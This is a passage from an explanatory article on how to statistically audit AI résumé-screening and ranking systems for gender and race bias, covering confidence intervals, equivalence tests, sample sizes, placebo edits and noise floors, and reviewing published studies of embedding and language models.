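| Arctic Embed (m), French | 162 places | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| E5 (base), English | 0.41 places | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| E5 (base), French | 525 places | −0.99 | 0.20 |

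Arctic Embed (m) is like System B. Changing the gendered words in a French profile moved it 162 places on average, but the moves favored women about as much as men. E5 (base) almost always favored the masculine version in English, but by less than half a place on average, and the top ten never changed. If an audit reported only direction, this result would look the same as E5's result in French, where the preference is just as consistent but the average move is 525 places, about an eighth of the whole list.

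The large averages overstate the practical effect, because most of the movement happened far below the ranks a recruiter would look at. The top-ten overlap is more relevant, but it comes from far fewer cases. If the twins are spread evenly over the languages, there are about 134 in each. A typical profile would reach the top ten of 4,019 for about one brief in 400, so each language would have only around 70 combinations of a twin and a brief that involve a top-ten place. An overlap of 0.20 is clearly poor, but the difference between 0.62 and 0.74 may not mean much.

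Balance on one kind of search also doesn't guarantee balance on another. When short queries replaced the briefs, Arctic Embed (m) leaned toward feminine profiles in French, with a correlation of 0.31. The model that Jouanneau and colleagues recommend as the best compromise, Arctic Embed (v2, l), was the most accurate on the briefs and showed little lean toward either gender in any language. But its top-ten overlap in Spanish was 0.53, so nearly half of the top-ten appearances depended on the gendered wording. Whether it is a good compromise depends on the standard of fairness, because it treats the two groups almost equally but is far from treating each applicant equally.

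### Pairs that share a résumé or a job

Some systems give the same application the same score every time, so it may seem that an audit of them has no uncertainty. But the auditor has still tested only a sample of the applications that the system will process, and another sample would give a somewhat different gap. For shortlist results, the standard error of the gap is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

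where n is the number of pairs. For System A it is 0.77 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured gap, here from 0.5 to 3.5 points. If auditors repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true gap.

This formula, like McNemar's test, treats each pair as independent evidence. That is wrong if many pairs share a résumé or a job. Suppose that System A's 1,000 pairs came from only ten résumés, each paired with 100 job ads. If one of those résumés contains an unusual phrase that makes the system react to a woman's name, the same phrase can produce dozens of flips. A common approximation divides the number of pairs by

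1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per résumé and ρ, which usually lies between 0 and 1, measures how similar their results are. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so the 1,000 pairs are worth about 92 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 2.5 points, and the 2-point gap could easily be luck. With four pairs per résumé, the divisor is only 1.3 and the gap remains significant.

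Gao and colleagues had four pairs for each job ad, so they drew whole ads at random, with replacement, and recalculated the gap 2,000 times. The spread of the results gave a confidence interval that allowed for pairs sharing an ad. None of their main conclusions changed. Jouanneau and colleagues resampled briefs and queries in the same way but kept the same twins each time, so their intervals account for the choice of project but not for the chance that a few unusual freelancers produced the result.

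Analyzing only part of the data can also break up the pairs. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions to test whether phrasing mattered, they ran a smaller set of applications, and Black applicants' ratings appeared to fall about 0.4 points below white applicants' on a five-point scale. This happened because their schedule had happened to put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under both names, the effect of the new wording was close to zero. An auditor should check that both groups have identical applications in every subset, not only in the full test.

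### Testing many things at once

An audit that tests enough models, groups and occupations is likely to find a significant difference by chance. With fourteen independent tests at the 5 percent level and no real bias, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent limit by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models for racial gaps, so a gap counted as significant only if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, was below 0.0036. Two models had seemed to favor Black applicants, Grok 4.1 Fast with a p-value of 0.019 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with one of 0.041, but neither result met the stricter limit.

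The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict when there are many tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m with 0.05 × k/m, then reports the last one that falls below its limit and all those before it. Vohra and Ravikiran applied this method to 36 comparisons, and none was significant after the correction.

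Either method works only if the auditor counts every test, including those left out of the report. An auditor who tries twenty occupations and reports only the one with the worst result has run twenty tests.

### Showing that a difference is small

System B's measured gap is zero, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −3.4 to +3.4 points, so the true gap could be larger than System A's. "We found no significant difference" is a weak statement, because an auditor can make it true by testing very few pairs. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about companies that claim to have shrunk a model without making it worse, since no difference is detectable with a small enough test.

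An equivalence test requires the auditor to show that the gap is small. The auditor sets a tolerance, say 1 percentage point in either direction, and starts by assuming that the gap is at least that large. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap of +1 or more and a gap of −1 or less. In practice, the auditor calculates a 90 percent confidence interval and checks whether all of it lies between −1 and +1. A small sample widens the interval, which now makes it harder for the system to pass.

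Huang and Hooker (2026) build an audit around this test in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. They developed it for insurance premiums but also intend it for hiring software. A system passes if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is "insufficient information" and the auditor has to collect more data.

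For System A, the 90 percent interval is 0.7 to 3.3 points. For System B, it is −2.8 to 2.8. The verdicts depend on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Fail | Insufficient information |
| 1 point | Insufficient information | Insufficient information |
| 4 points | Pass | Pass |

System A's gap is statistically significant in every row, even the one where it passes. Real audits can also find a significant gap that is within the tolerance. Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than white applicants, with a 95 percent interval that just excluded zero. The difference was therefore probably real, but the equivalence test showed that it was smaller than 0.090 points, the tolerance they had set.

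In their test of rankings, they could not rule out a penalty of 0.067 places with the first 150 lists, but could after adding 600 more. They disclosed that they had seen the first result before deciding to extend the test, which matters because adding data until a test passes makes it pass too often. They also took their tolerances from effects reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. A result within those tolerances shows that the effect in hiring is smaller than the earlier one, but not that it is small enough to be acceptable.

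Yashwant and colleagues require auditors to set limits before calculating anything. They use the term "threshold-shopping" for choosing limits after seeing the results. Their own limits are a mean score change of 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 and a flip rate of 5 percent. They also permit a second, looser set for executives, as long as the report shows and labels both sets.

Their overall risk score can hide severe treatment of one group because it averages across all of them. It gives three points for a failed check and one for a borderline check, then divides the total by the maximum possible. With nine measures and ten versions of each résumé, there are 90 checks. A system that failed all nine measures for older women with disabilities and passed everything else would score 27 out of 270, or 10 percent. The report would label that system "low risk", as it does any system scoring under 15 percent.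 A report should therefore give the result for each group separately.

The tolerance should also reflect which mistake is worse. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, which prioritizes avoiding false accusations, from screening for violations, where the priority is to miss as few as possible. With a 1-point tolerance, an employer checking its own software should investigate System A, because much of the interval lies above 1 point. A regulator who wanted to prove that the gap exceeded 1 point would need more pairs.

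### How many pairs to test

Power is the probability that a test will detect a gap of a given size if it exists. Auditors often aim for 80 percent, which still means missing one real gap in five. The *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* uses a formula from Connor (1987) for the number of pairs:

n = [ 1.96√f + 0.84√(f − δ²) ]² / δ²

Here f is the flip rate and δ is the gap to detect. The number 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and 0.84 to 80 percent power.

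| Gap to detect | Flip rate 6% | Flip rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | about 1,200 pairs | about 5,900 pairs |
| 1 point | about 4,700 pairs | about 23,500 pairs |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. A higher flip rate also increases the number needed, because flips in both directions add noise that makes the difference between them harder to detect. With 1,000 pairs, an audit of System A had about a 73 percent chance of detecting its 2-point gap. An audit of System B would need more than twenty times as many pairs to detect a 1-point gap.

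Showing no gap takes slightly more pairs. If the true gap is zero, an 80 percent chance of passing with a 1-point tolerance requires about 5,100 pairs at a flip rate of 6 percent and 25,700 at 30 percent. All of these numbers assume independent pairs, so an auditor who reuses résumés needs to multiply them by the clustering divisor.

The auditor can't know the flip rate in advance, but a pilot with a few hundred pairs gives a rough estimate. Huang and Hooker recommend using a pilot or data from an earlier audit. The auditor can then set the final sample size and not change it.

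Detecting a difference in scores takes far fewer pairs than detecting one in shortlist decisions. If the score differences between the two versions have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 280 pairs give an 80 percent chance of detecting a mean difference of half a point. The shortlist still needs its own test, because a half-point difference may or may not change who gets an interview.

### When yes-or-no results mislead

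Heckman and Siegelman (1993) identified a problem with yes-or-no outcomes that testing more pairs cannot solve. Callback rates can differ even if the two applications are identical and the employer has no prejudice, and they can be equal even if the employer is prejudiced.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, describes an employer who interviews anyone whose estimated ability exceeds a threshold. The résumé shows only part of that ability. Suppose the employer thinks Black and white applicants are equally able on average, but that the hidden part varies more among white applicants. An applicant with a weak résumé needs an exceptionally good hidden part to pass the threshold, which is more likely in the group that varies more. An applicant with a strong résumé only needs to avoid an exceptionally bad hidden part, which is easier in the group that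 varies less.

If x is the quality of the résumé, c the threshold, p any penalty for race and σ the spread of the hidden part, the probability of an interview is

Φ( (x − p − c) / σ )

where Φ again gives the share of a bell curve below a value. Let σ be 2 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, and compare a résumé 1 point below the threshold with one 1 point above it:

| Résumé | White | Black, no penalty | Black, half-point penalty |
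|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 point below) | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Strong (1 point above) | 69% | 84% | 69% |

With no penalty, researchers who sent out only weak résumés would conclude that the employer discriminated against Black applicants, and those who sent out only strong résumés would conclude the opposite. With a half-point penalty, those who sent out only strong résumés would find no difference.

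Neumark's correction uses both the weak and the strong résumés. For the employer with the half-point penalty, the first step is to convert the callback rates back into positions on the bell curve. Moving from the weak résumé to the strong one raises the position from −0.5 to 0.5 for white applicants, an increase of 1, and from −1.5 to 0.5 for Black applicants, an increase of 2. The same improvement had twice the effect for Black applicants, so the hidden part varies half as much among them. Multiplying each position by its group's spread (2 for white applicants, 1 for Black applicants) gives −1 and 1 for white applicants and −1.5 and 0.5 for Black applicants. The difference between the groups is half a point for both résumés, which is the penalty.

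The method assumes that employers use a threshold, that the hidden part follows a bell curve, and that a better résumé adds the same amount to an employer's estimate for both groups. The last assumption fails if, for example, employers discount Black applicants' degrees. A study that varies several qualifications can partly check this assumption, because if it holds, each qualification should give the same ratio between the groups.

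The 2004 study by Bertrand and Mullainathan happened to vary résumé quality, as the correction requires. Better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white applicants but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black applicants. This may mean that employers gave Black applicants less credit for their qualifications. Neumark points out that greater variation in Black applicants' unobserved qualifications would produce the same pattern. If so, and if most of the résumés fell below employers' thresholds, the extra variation would have helped Black applicants, and the raw gap would understate the penalty. But when applied to other field experiments on hiring, the correction reduced about half of the estimates to near zero or made them statistically insignificant.

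Access to scores removes most of this problem. An auditor who could see the employer's estimates in the example would find an average difference of zero without the penalty and half a point with it, for weak and strong résumés alike, regardless of the threshold or the spread. Neumark notes that studies of prices, such as quotes for car repairs, are simpler for the same reason.

Some of the problem remains when the software gives only a yes or no, as in the tests by Gao and colleagues. GPT-3.5-turbo gave a yes to 91 percent of applicants and GPT-oss-120b to 13 percent, so the same profiles were well above one model's threshold and well below the other's, which makes it risky to compare the size of their racial gaps. Similarly, if a model uses a coarse scale and rates almost every strong applicant 5 out of 5, a small penalty may not show up among them.

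Testers also can't tell from the scores why one group scores lower. A model may give women lower scores because it uses sex to predict some skill that the résumé doesn't mention. Economists call this statistical discrimination and distinguish it from simple prejudice. Neumark argues that the distinction doesn't matter for a legal finding, since US employers may not base such predictions on race or sex.

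People can also disagree about whether the gaps in the unprejudiced employer's column are spurious. Heckman and Siegelman do not count them as discrimination, because the employer values the two groups equally. But a Black applicant with the weak résumé is half as likely to get an interview as a white applicant with the same résumé, and under the input-swap criterion that is unfair whatever the reason. The gap reverses for stronger applicants, so a test at one level of quality is little guide to the others. An auditor should therefore include weak, middling and strong résumés in roughly the proportions that the employer receives, and report the gap at each level.

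## Telling bias from ordinary instability

A candidate who drops from fourth to seventh under a new name might also have dropped if the auditor had resubmitted the original résumé or corrected a typing error. Auditors use repeated runs and placebo edits to measure how much ranks change for reasons like these, and a positive control to check whether the audit could have detected a bias.

### The three controls

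The simplest way to measure random variation is to submit each unchanged application several times with the same settings and record how far its score and rank move. If changing the names moves candidates no further than resubmitting does, random variation is enough to explain the movement. The auditor should submit the different versions of the applications in a random order, because a provider may update its model partway through the test.

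Auditors sometimes try to remove the variation by setting a language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, tried this with models making decisions about fictional patients. Three of the four models they ran on their own computer then gave the same answers every time, but a model they reached over the internet still changed its decision in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Even when this works, an auditor should keep the employer's settings.

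The noise floor also has to be measured on the same system and decision being audited. At normal settings, one model changed its decision in 8.7 percent of comparisons between identical runs, but the rate varied by decision. It was 2.2 percent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 percent for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent. The 8.7 percent figure came from sixteen cases, whereas an earlier attempt with only four had produced 13.6 percent.

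A placebo edit changes a résumé without changing what it suggests about protected characteristics such as gender or race. Replacing "Emily" with "Sarah" is one example. If that changes a candidate's result as much as replacing "Emily" with "Greg", the system may be sensitive to names in general rather than to gender. The placebo should resemble the real edit in kind, length and position, so a typing error halfway down the page is a poor placebo for a new name at the top.

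In a positive control, the auditor plants a bias of known size, for instance by subtracting one point from the score of the woman's version of each résumé, and then runs the usual analysis. If the analysis misses the planted bias, a result of "no bias" may only mean the test was too weak.

### Seven runs of four models

Ul Haq and colleagues used repeated runs to interpret their name and label tests. They had 572 real CVs without names and 11 job descriptions, one for each occupation. They tested four models. JEV and Laya assign probabilities to a fixed set of answers and write no text, while GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol are OpenAI language models. All four answered the same questions about skills, experience and other criteria, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

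The researchers scored every unchanged CV seven times. They then added a line with a name, gender, ethnicity or origin to one CV at a time and scored it again. The table gives the standard deviation of a CV's score and rank across runs, then the share of the top five that lost their places.

| Model | Score variation between runs | Rank variation between runs | Top five displaced by a rerun | Top five displaced by an added line |
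|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 4.46 places | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.95 places | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.67 places | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0 | 0 | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

Adding the line "Ethnicity: Asian" displaced half of Luna's shortlisted candidates, the highest figure for Luna, but this does not by itself show severe discrimination. Adding "Ethnicity: White" displaced 38.9 percent, and a rerun with no added line displaced 29.6 percent. Luna's shortlists changed often because it gave many candidates tied scores near the cut-off. Across all 572 CVs, the Asian label raised the average rank by 0.18 places, which was not a significant change.

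Luna's noise could also hide a real bias. When each CV gets one score per version, the average difference between two versions has a standard error of at least about

√2 × σ / √572

where σ is the variation in a score between runs. This gives 0.03 points for JEV, 0.08 for Sol and 0.24 for Luna. To have an 80 percent chance of being detected, a gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is 0.08 points for JEV, 0.24 for Sol and 0.68 for Luna. The test could therefore detect JEV's advantage of 0.12 points for CVs marked female, even though a single JEV score varies by four times as much. Luna's measured advantage for the same label was larger, at 0.33 points, but not statistically significant. Ul Haq and colleagues rightly warn that the lack of significant effects in the two GPT models does not imply that they are unbiased.

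The medical audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports the noise floor and the smallest detectable effect beside its estimates, so readers can judge what a null result might have missed. It also uses the same random seed for both versions of a case. The seed is a number that fixes the model's random choices, so sharing it can cancel out some of the noise. OpenAI's interface offered no seed setting for Luna or Sol.

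### Different baselines

In Sol's results, oddly, adding a name or label displaced fewer candidates than changing nothing. This is probably because the two percentages measure different things, as the added lines are unlikely to have made Sol more consistent.

To measure how much reruns changed the shortlist, Ul Haq and colleagues rescored the whole pool in each run and compared its top five with a shortlist based on the average of all seven runs. To measure the effect of an added line, they rescored only the CV containing it and kept every competitor's score fixed. A candidate can therefore lose a place in a rerun because a competitor's score rose, but an added line can displace a candidate only by lowering that candidate's own score.

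Suppose a shortlisted candidate usually scores one point more than the best candidate below the cut-off, and scores vary with Sol's standard deviation of 1.43 points. If both candidates are rescored, the shortlisted one falls behind 31 percent of the time. If only the shortlisted candidate is rescored and the competitor keeps their usual score, this happens 24 percent of the time. A test that rescores only the résumé with an added line could therefore displace fewer candidates than a full rerun, even if the line has no effect.

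The reference shortlists may also differ. A shortlist from a single run includes some candidates who scored well by luck and will tend to drop out on a rerun, whatever the auditor adds. Averaging seven runs reduces the effect of luck. Because the baselines differ, subtracting one percentage from the other would not give the effect of the added line for Sol or any other model.

The seven runs already contain the data for a fairer comparison. The auditor can take the ranks from one run, replace a single CV's score with its score from another run, and check whether a shortlisted candidate drops out. Repeating this for every CV and every pair of runs, and counting the dropouts, would give a noise floor measured the same way as the figures for added lines.

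There are also only 55 shortlisted CVs, five for each of eleven jobs, so one CV accounts for about 1.8 percentage points. JEV's rerun figure of 2.9 percent and its highest figure for an added line, 8.2 percent, differ by about three CVs.

### Why reruns are not enough

Laya gave every CV exactly the same score in all seven runs, so its noise floor was zero and any displacement after an edit looks like an effect of the edit's meaning. "Gender: Female" displaced 15.7 percent of Laya's shortlisted candidates and "Gender: Male" displaced 17.6 percent, but an auditor who relied on reruns might call the first result gender bias.

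Almost any added line pushed candidates down, typically by one or two places, though the line identifying a candidate as Black raised the average rank by 0.72 places. Adding a man's name lowered the average rank by 1.00 place, and adding a woman's name lowered it by 1.91. Since men's names also caused a drop, gender could account for at most the difference of 0.91 places. Even that difference may reflect the particular names, because the test used only two per gender.

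Repeated runs cannot detect this problem because they never change the text. The study's abstract mentions a noise floor based on name substitutions and typing errors, but the one in the results comes only from reruns. Adding a neutral line, such as "Reference: 4172", would have shown how much of Laya's reaction was unrelated to gender or ethnicity.

### Swapping names within a group

Laya's results show why placebo edits are needed, and Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran them in *Small Changes, Large Consequences* on four embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere and Mistral. They used 525 résumés written by a language model, 1,175 real ones, and 154 job ads from LinkedIn. The résumés had no names, so the researchers added first names from four lists of 100, one each for Black women, white women, Black men and white men, and used the surname Williams throughout.

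The researchers then changed the names to suggest a different gender or race and counted how often a résumé in the top five dropped out. On average, 45.75 percent of the artificial résumés did. Rates were lower for longer shortlists, but even with a top 100, more than 12 percent dropped out for every model.

As their main placebo, Seshadri and colleagues replaced each name with another from the same group that appeared about as often in a large collection of text. This displaced candidates about as often as changing their gender or race did. They also replaced ten random characters with neighboring ones on the keyboard and, in another test, replaced line breaks with spaces. These edits generally displaced fewer candidates than new names did, but for Mistral's model, the spacing change alone displaced 72.76 percent of the top five.

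The conclusion can therefore depend on the choice of placebo. An auditor who compared the demographic swaps only with typing errors would find a large excess and might attribute it to race or gender. The swaps between same-group names suggest that much of the excess comes from changing the name at all. These swaps are also an imperfect placebo, because two white women's names can suggest different ages or social classes.

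Similar totals can also hide a difference in direction. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's displaced 63.28 percent of the top five, while changing a woman's name to a man's displaced 27.93 percent. General sensitivity to names would not explain such a large difference. The other three models displaced more candidates when a woman's name became a man's. An auditor who averaged the two directions, or the four models, would miss these differences.

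Language models can be just as sensitive to presentation. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* tested 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations. The researchers rewrote résumés to be wordier, to use paragraphs instead of bullet points, to sound more polished, or to look like badly converted files. An automatic check rejected versions that had lost or gained relevant facts. When both candidates in a comparison got the same kind of rewrite, the models' verdicts changed in 28.5 to 45.6 percent of cases, including changes to or from a tie.

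### Subtracting the placebo effect

Suppose an auditor takes 400 shortlisted résumés with white women's names and makes two new versions of each, one with a Black woman's name and one with a different white woman's name. Both versions face the same fixed competitors. The invented results are:

| | Stays with another white name | Drops out with another white name |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a Black name | 250 | 30 |
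| Drops out with a Black name | 50 | 70 |

The Black names displace 120 résumés, or 30 percent, and the other white names displace 100, or 25 percent. Subtracting one from the other leaves an excess of 5 percentage points. The uncertainty comes mainly from the 80 résumés for which the two versions had different results:

√( 80 − (50 − 30)²/400 ) / 400 = 2.2 percentage points

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points. Changing the race that a name suggests probably displaced more candidates than changing the name alone, but the extra displacement could be very small. With the same proportions and only 55 shortlisted résumés, as in the test by Ul Haq and colleagues, the interval would run from about −7 to 17 points. The calculation treats the résumés as independent and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of names, so an interval that accounted for both should be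 wider.

The auditor should then run the test in reverse, replacing Black names with white ones. If the number of displaced candidates exceeds the placebo's by just as much as before, the system may be reacting to the contrast between names without favoring either group.

Subtraction works less well for flip rates. Suppose that a system shortlists a candidate with probability p₀ under a man's name and p₁ under a woman's name. If the auditor runs each version once, the results differ with probability

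p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½(f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²

Here f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀) is how often two runs with the man's name differ, and f₁ is the same for the woman's name. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that the effect of the name appears only as a square, so small effects almost disappear. Suppose the man's version makes the shortlist 50 percent of the time and the woman's 40 percent. The average noise floor is then 49 percent and the flip rate is 50 percent, so a ten-point disadvantage for women adds only one point to the flip rate.

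The flip rate can even fall below the noise floor if the auditor measures the noise floor on only one version. Suppose the system shortlists the man 80 percent of the time and the woman 90 percent of the time. Two runs under the man's name then differ 32 percent of the time, but one run under each name differs only 26 percent of the time. A flip rate at or below the noise floor therefore does not show that a system is fair. The difference between the two shortlist rates is ten points in both examples, so testing that difference directly is better, with enough pairs to average out the noise.

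### Checking that the audit could have found a bias

*Minimal But Conditional* (preprint, July 2026) observes that audits rarely confirm that their method can detect bias at all. It tested three current language models and used a positive control to confirm that the models recognized real differences in candidate quality. The researcher also tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, less formal prompts and language about culture fit, but bias by race and gender remained very small. The models did favor candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the study had constructed the résumés, not from bias against an age group.

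The quality check matters because a system that ignores most of the résumé can look fair. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, two keyword-matching programs changed only 4 to 5 percent of their decisions after a résumé was rewritten, but they gave the stronger candidate a higher score less than half the time. Laya was perfectly consistent between runs but barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

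But an audit can be too weak to detect a model's bias even if the model passes the quality check. Removing a required qualification might lower a score by ten points, while a penalty for a name might be only a third of a point. To find out whether the audit can detect a penalty that small, the auditor must deliberately introduce one and check whether the audit detects it.

The simplest way to plant a penalty is to subtract it from stored scores. With 572 pairs, the analysis would detect a planted penalty of 0.3 points only about 23 percent of the time at Luna's level of noise, but almost every time at JEV's. Repeating this with larger penalties shows how big a bias has to be before the audit is likely to find it.

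Subtracting points after the system has scored the résumés tests only the analysis. The audit would find the planted penalty even if a program had accidentally removed the names before the system read the résumés. To test the whole process, the auditor can instruct a copy of the system to mark down applicants with women's names and run the full audit on it. This would reveal missing names or mislabeled versions, though an explicit instruction may produce a cruder bias than a model learns from data.

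### Whether instability is unfair in itself

One view is that instability is only a measurement problem. If random variation affects men and women equally, neither group gains from it. Such a system satisfies the input-swap criterion when the auditor compares average scores. The noise makes real bias harder to find, but the auditor can compensate with more runs and more résumés.

Others consider the instability itself unfair, since a candidate may miss an interview because of which run the employer happened to use. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) proposes measuring arbitrariness by how much the predictions of different models vary, a measure it calls self-consistency. The same idea applies to repeated runs of one model. Two runs give the same result 90.5 percent of the time for a candidate who is shortlisted in 95 percent of runs, but only 50 percent of the time for one who is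 shortlisted in half of them. An audit can find no gap between groups even when many candidates' results are this unstable.

The case for calling a partly random score unfair is strongest when an employer has advertised the criteria for a job, because applicants put time into showing that they meet those criteria and the employer then presents the score as a judgment of merit. A defender of the system could reply that employers have no general duty to choose efficiently, and that drawing lots between equally good candidates is fair. Noise mostly affects candidates near the cut-off, whose scores are similar anyway. But similar scores are weak evidence of equal ability when the scores are poor. Luna separated suitable from unsuitable candidates only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.647, where 0.5 is chance.

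Arbitrariness is more serious when many employers use the same system. Suppose a candidate applies for ten similar jobs and has a 50 percent chance of making each shortlist. If each employer's run is independent, the candidate has about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten. If the system is deterministic and scores the résumé lower for something harmless, such as its line breaks, the candidate could miss all ten. Switching to another model may not help much, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes and warned that employers could systematically screen out the same applicants.

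On this argument, Laya's sensitivity to harmless edits could do more damage than Luna's randomness, even though Laya looks better in a test of repeated runs. Neither is enough to establish discrimination by race or gender. Seshadri and colleagues write that sensitivity to small edits still produces "disparate outcomes", whatever its cause. That fairly describes Mistral's model, which displaced far more candidates when a man's name became a woman's. But if a woman loses her place because her name is Emily and not Sarah, the decision is arbitrary, and other women may have gained from it.

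An audit should therefore report the gap between groups, how often decisions change between runs, and how often they change after placebo edits. Randomness and sensitivity to harmless edits need separate figures because they have different remedies. Averaging seven runs would cut the variation in Luna's scores from 4.1 points to about 1.6, but it would not change Laya's scores, because Laya gives the same résumé the same score every time.

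## What tests of language models have found, and why they disagree

Published results differ on which group hiring software favors. A widely quoted study from 2024 found that white names usually did better than Black ones. Several later studies found small advantages for women and Black applicants, and others found no reliable difference. The studies used different models, names, instructions and measures, so averaging their results would mean little.

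### What the 85 percent figure counts

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, all derived from the language model Mistral-7B. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and put names typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men at the top of the résumés. For each job description, they selected the 10 percent of résumés most similar to it. They then tested whether one group's names appeared significantly more often than another's among the selected résumés.

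Testing three models on nine occupations gives 27 tests. The models favored White names over Black names in 85.1 percent of them, Black names in 8.6 percent, and neither in the rest. (These shares don't match whole numbers of tests out of 27, so they probably average over several versions of each test.) The models favored men's names over women's in 51.9 percent of tests and women's in 11.1 percent.

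The 85 percent is therefore a share of tests, not the size of a gap. Suppose a system selects 10,000 résumés in each test, 5,200 with white names and 4,800 with Black names. That split is statistically significant, so the system would favor white names in all 27 tests, although the impact ratio would be 0.92. Now suppose another system selects 7,000 résumés with white names and 3,000 with Black names in nine of the tests, and splits the others evenly. It would favor white names in only 33 percent of the tests, but Black applicants in those nine would face a much larger gap.

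The figure is easy to misread. The University of Washington, where the researchers work, wrote that the models "favored white-associated names 85% of the time". A reader could take this to mean that a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85 times in 100. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan 2025), the researchers' summary for policy readers, can be misread in the same way. It says that résumés with Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with those with Black women's names, but 14.8 percent is the share of tests in which Black men's names came out ahead.

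Which group's names were favored also depended on how common the names were. In the main tests, the white names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, to match the ratio of white to Black people in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were about as rare as the Black ones, Black names were favored in 51.9 percent of tests and white names in 22.2 percent.

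If white applicants do tend to have more common names, the main tests are closer to what applicants would experience, while the tests with matched names are closer to isolating race. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat white and male identities as the default. This does not easily explain the reversal, because the matched names were still distinctively white.

All three models were among the best open embedding models in April 2024. The study is good evidence that those models responded to names, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

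### Fourteen models and one prompt

Gao and colleagues' one-word test, published in June 2026, compared fourteen language models, each judging one applicant at a time. The models judged 24,024 Black–white pairs, and all but one also judged 48,048 male–female pairs. The names came from the lists that Bertrand and Mullainathan, and Kline and colleagues, had used to test human employers.

The table shows gaps in percentage points. A positive race gap means that white names got more yeses, and a positive gender gap means that men's names did. Parentheses mark gaps that are not significant after correction for the number of models.

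| Model | Yeses in the race test | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | (−0.14) | (+0.11) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | −0.53 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | −5.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | (−0.37) | (−0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | (−0.40) | no data |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
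| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | (−0.18) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM 5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model to favor white names or men. In pairs where only one applicant got a yes, it favored the white applicant 953 times to 443 and the man 1,750 times to 827. Of the thirteen later models, seven favored Black names and six showed no clear racial gap. Nine of the twelve with gender results favored women.

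A gap of the same number of percentage points can matter more when fewer applicants get through. Claude 3 Haiku answered yes for about 28 percent of women and 22 percent of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes for nearly everyone, so its racial gap is an impact ratio of 0.98.

GPT-oss-120b answered yes for 13 percent of applicants in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, although both tests used the same prompt and job ads. That difference is far larger than any gap between groups, and it suggests that something other than the names changed between the tests. It doesn't necessarily invalidate the comparisons, because both versions in a pair faced the same conditions.

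### Whether bias has reversed

Gao and colleagues describe their main finding as a reversal across model generations. They suggest that early models reproduced patterns in their training text, that later training to make models behave well (called alignment or post-training) led them to favor minority candidates, and that better alignment then brought them closer to neutral.

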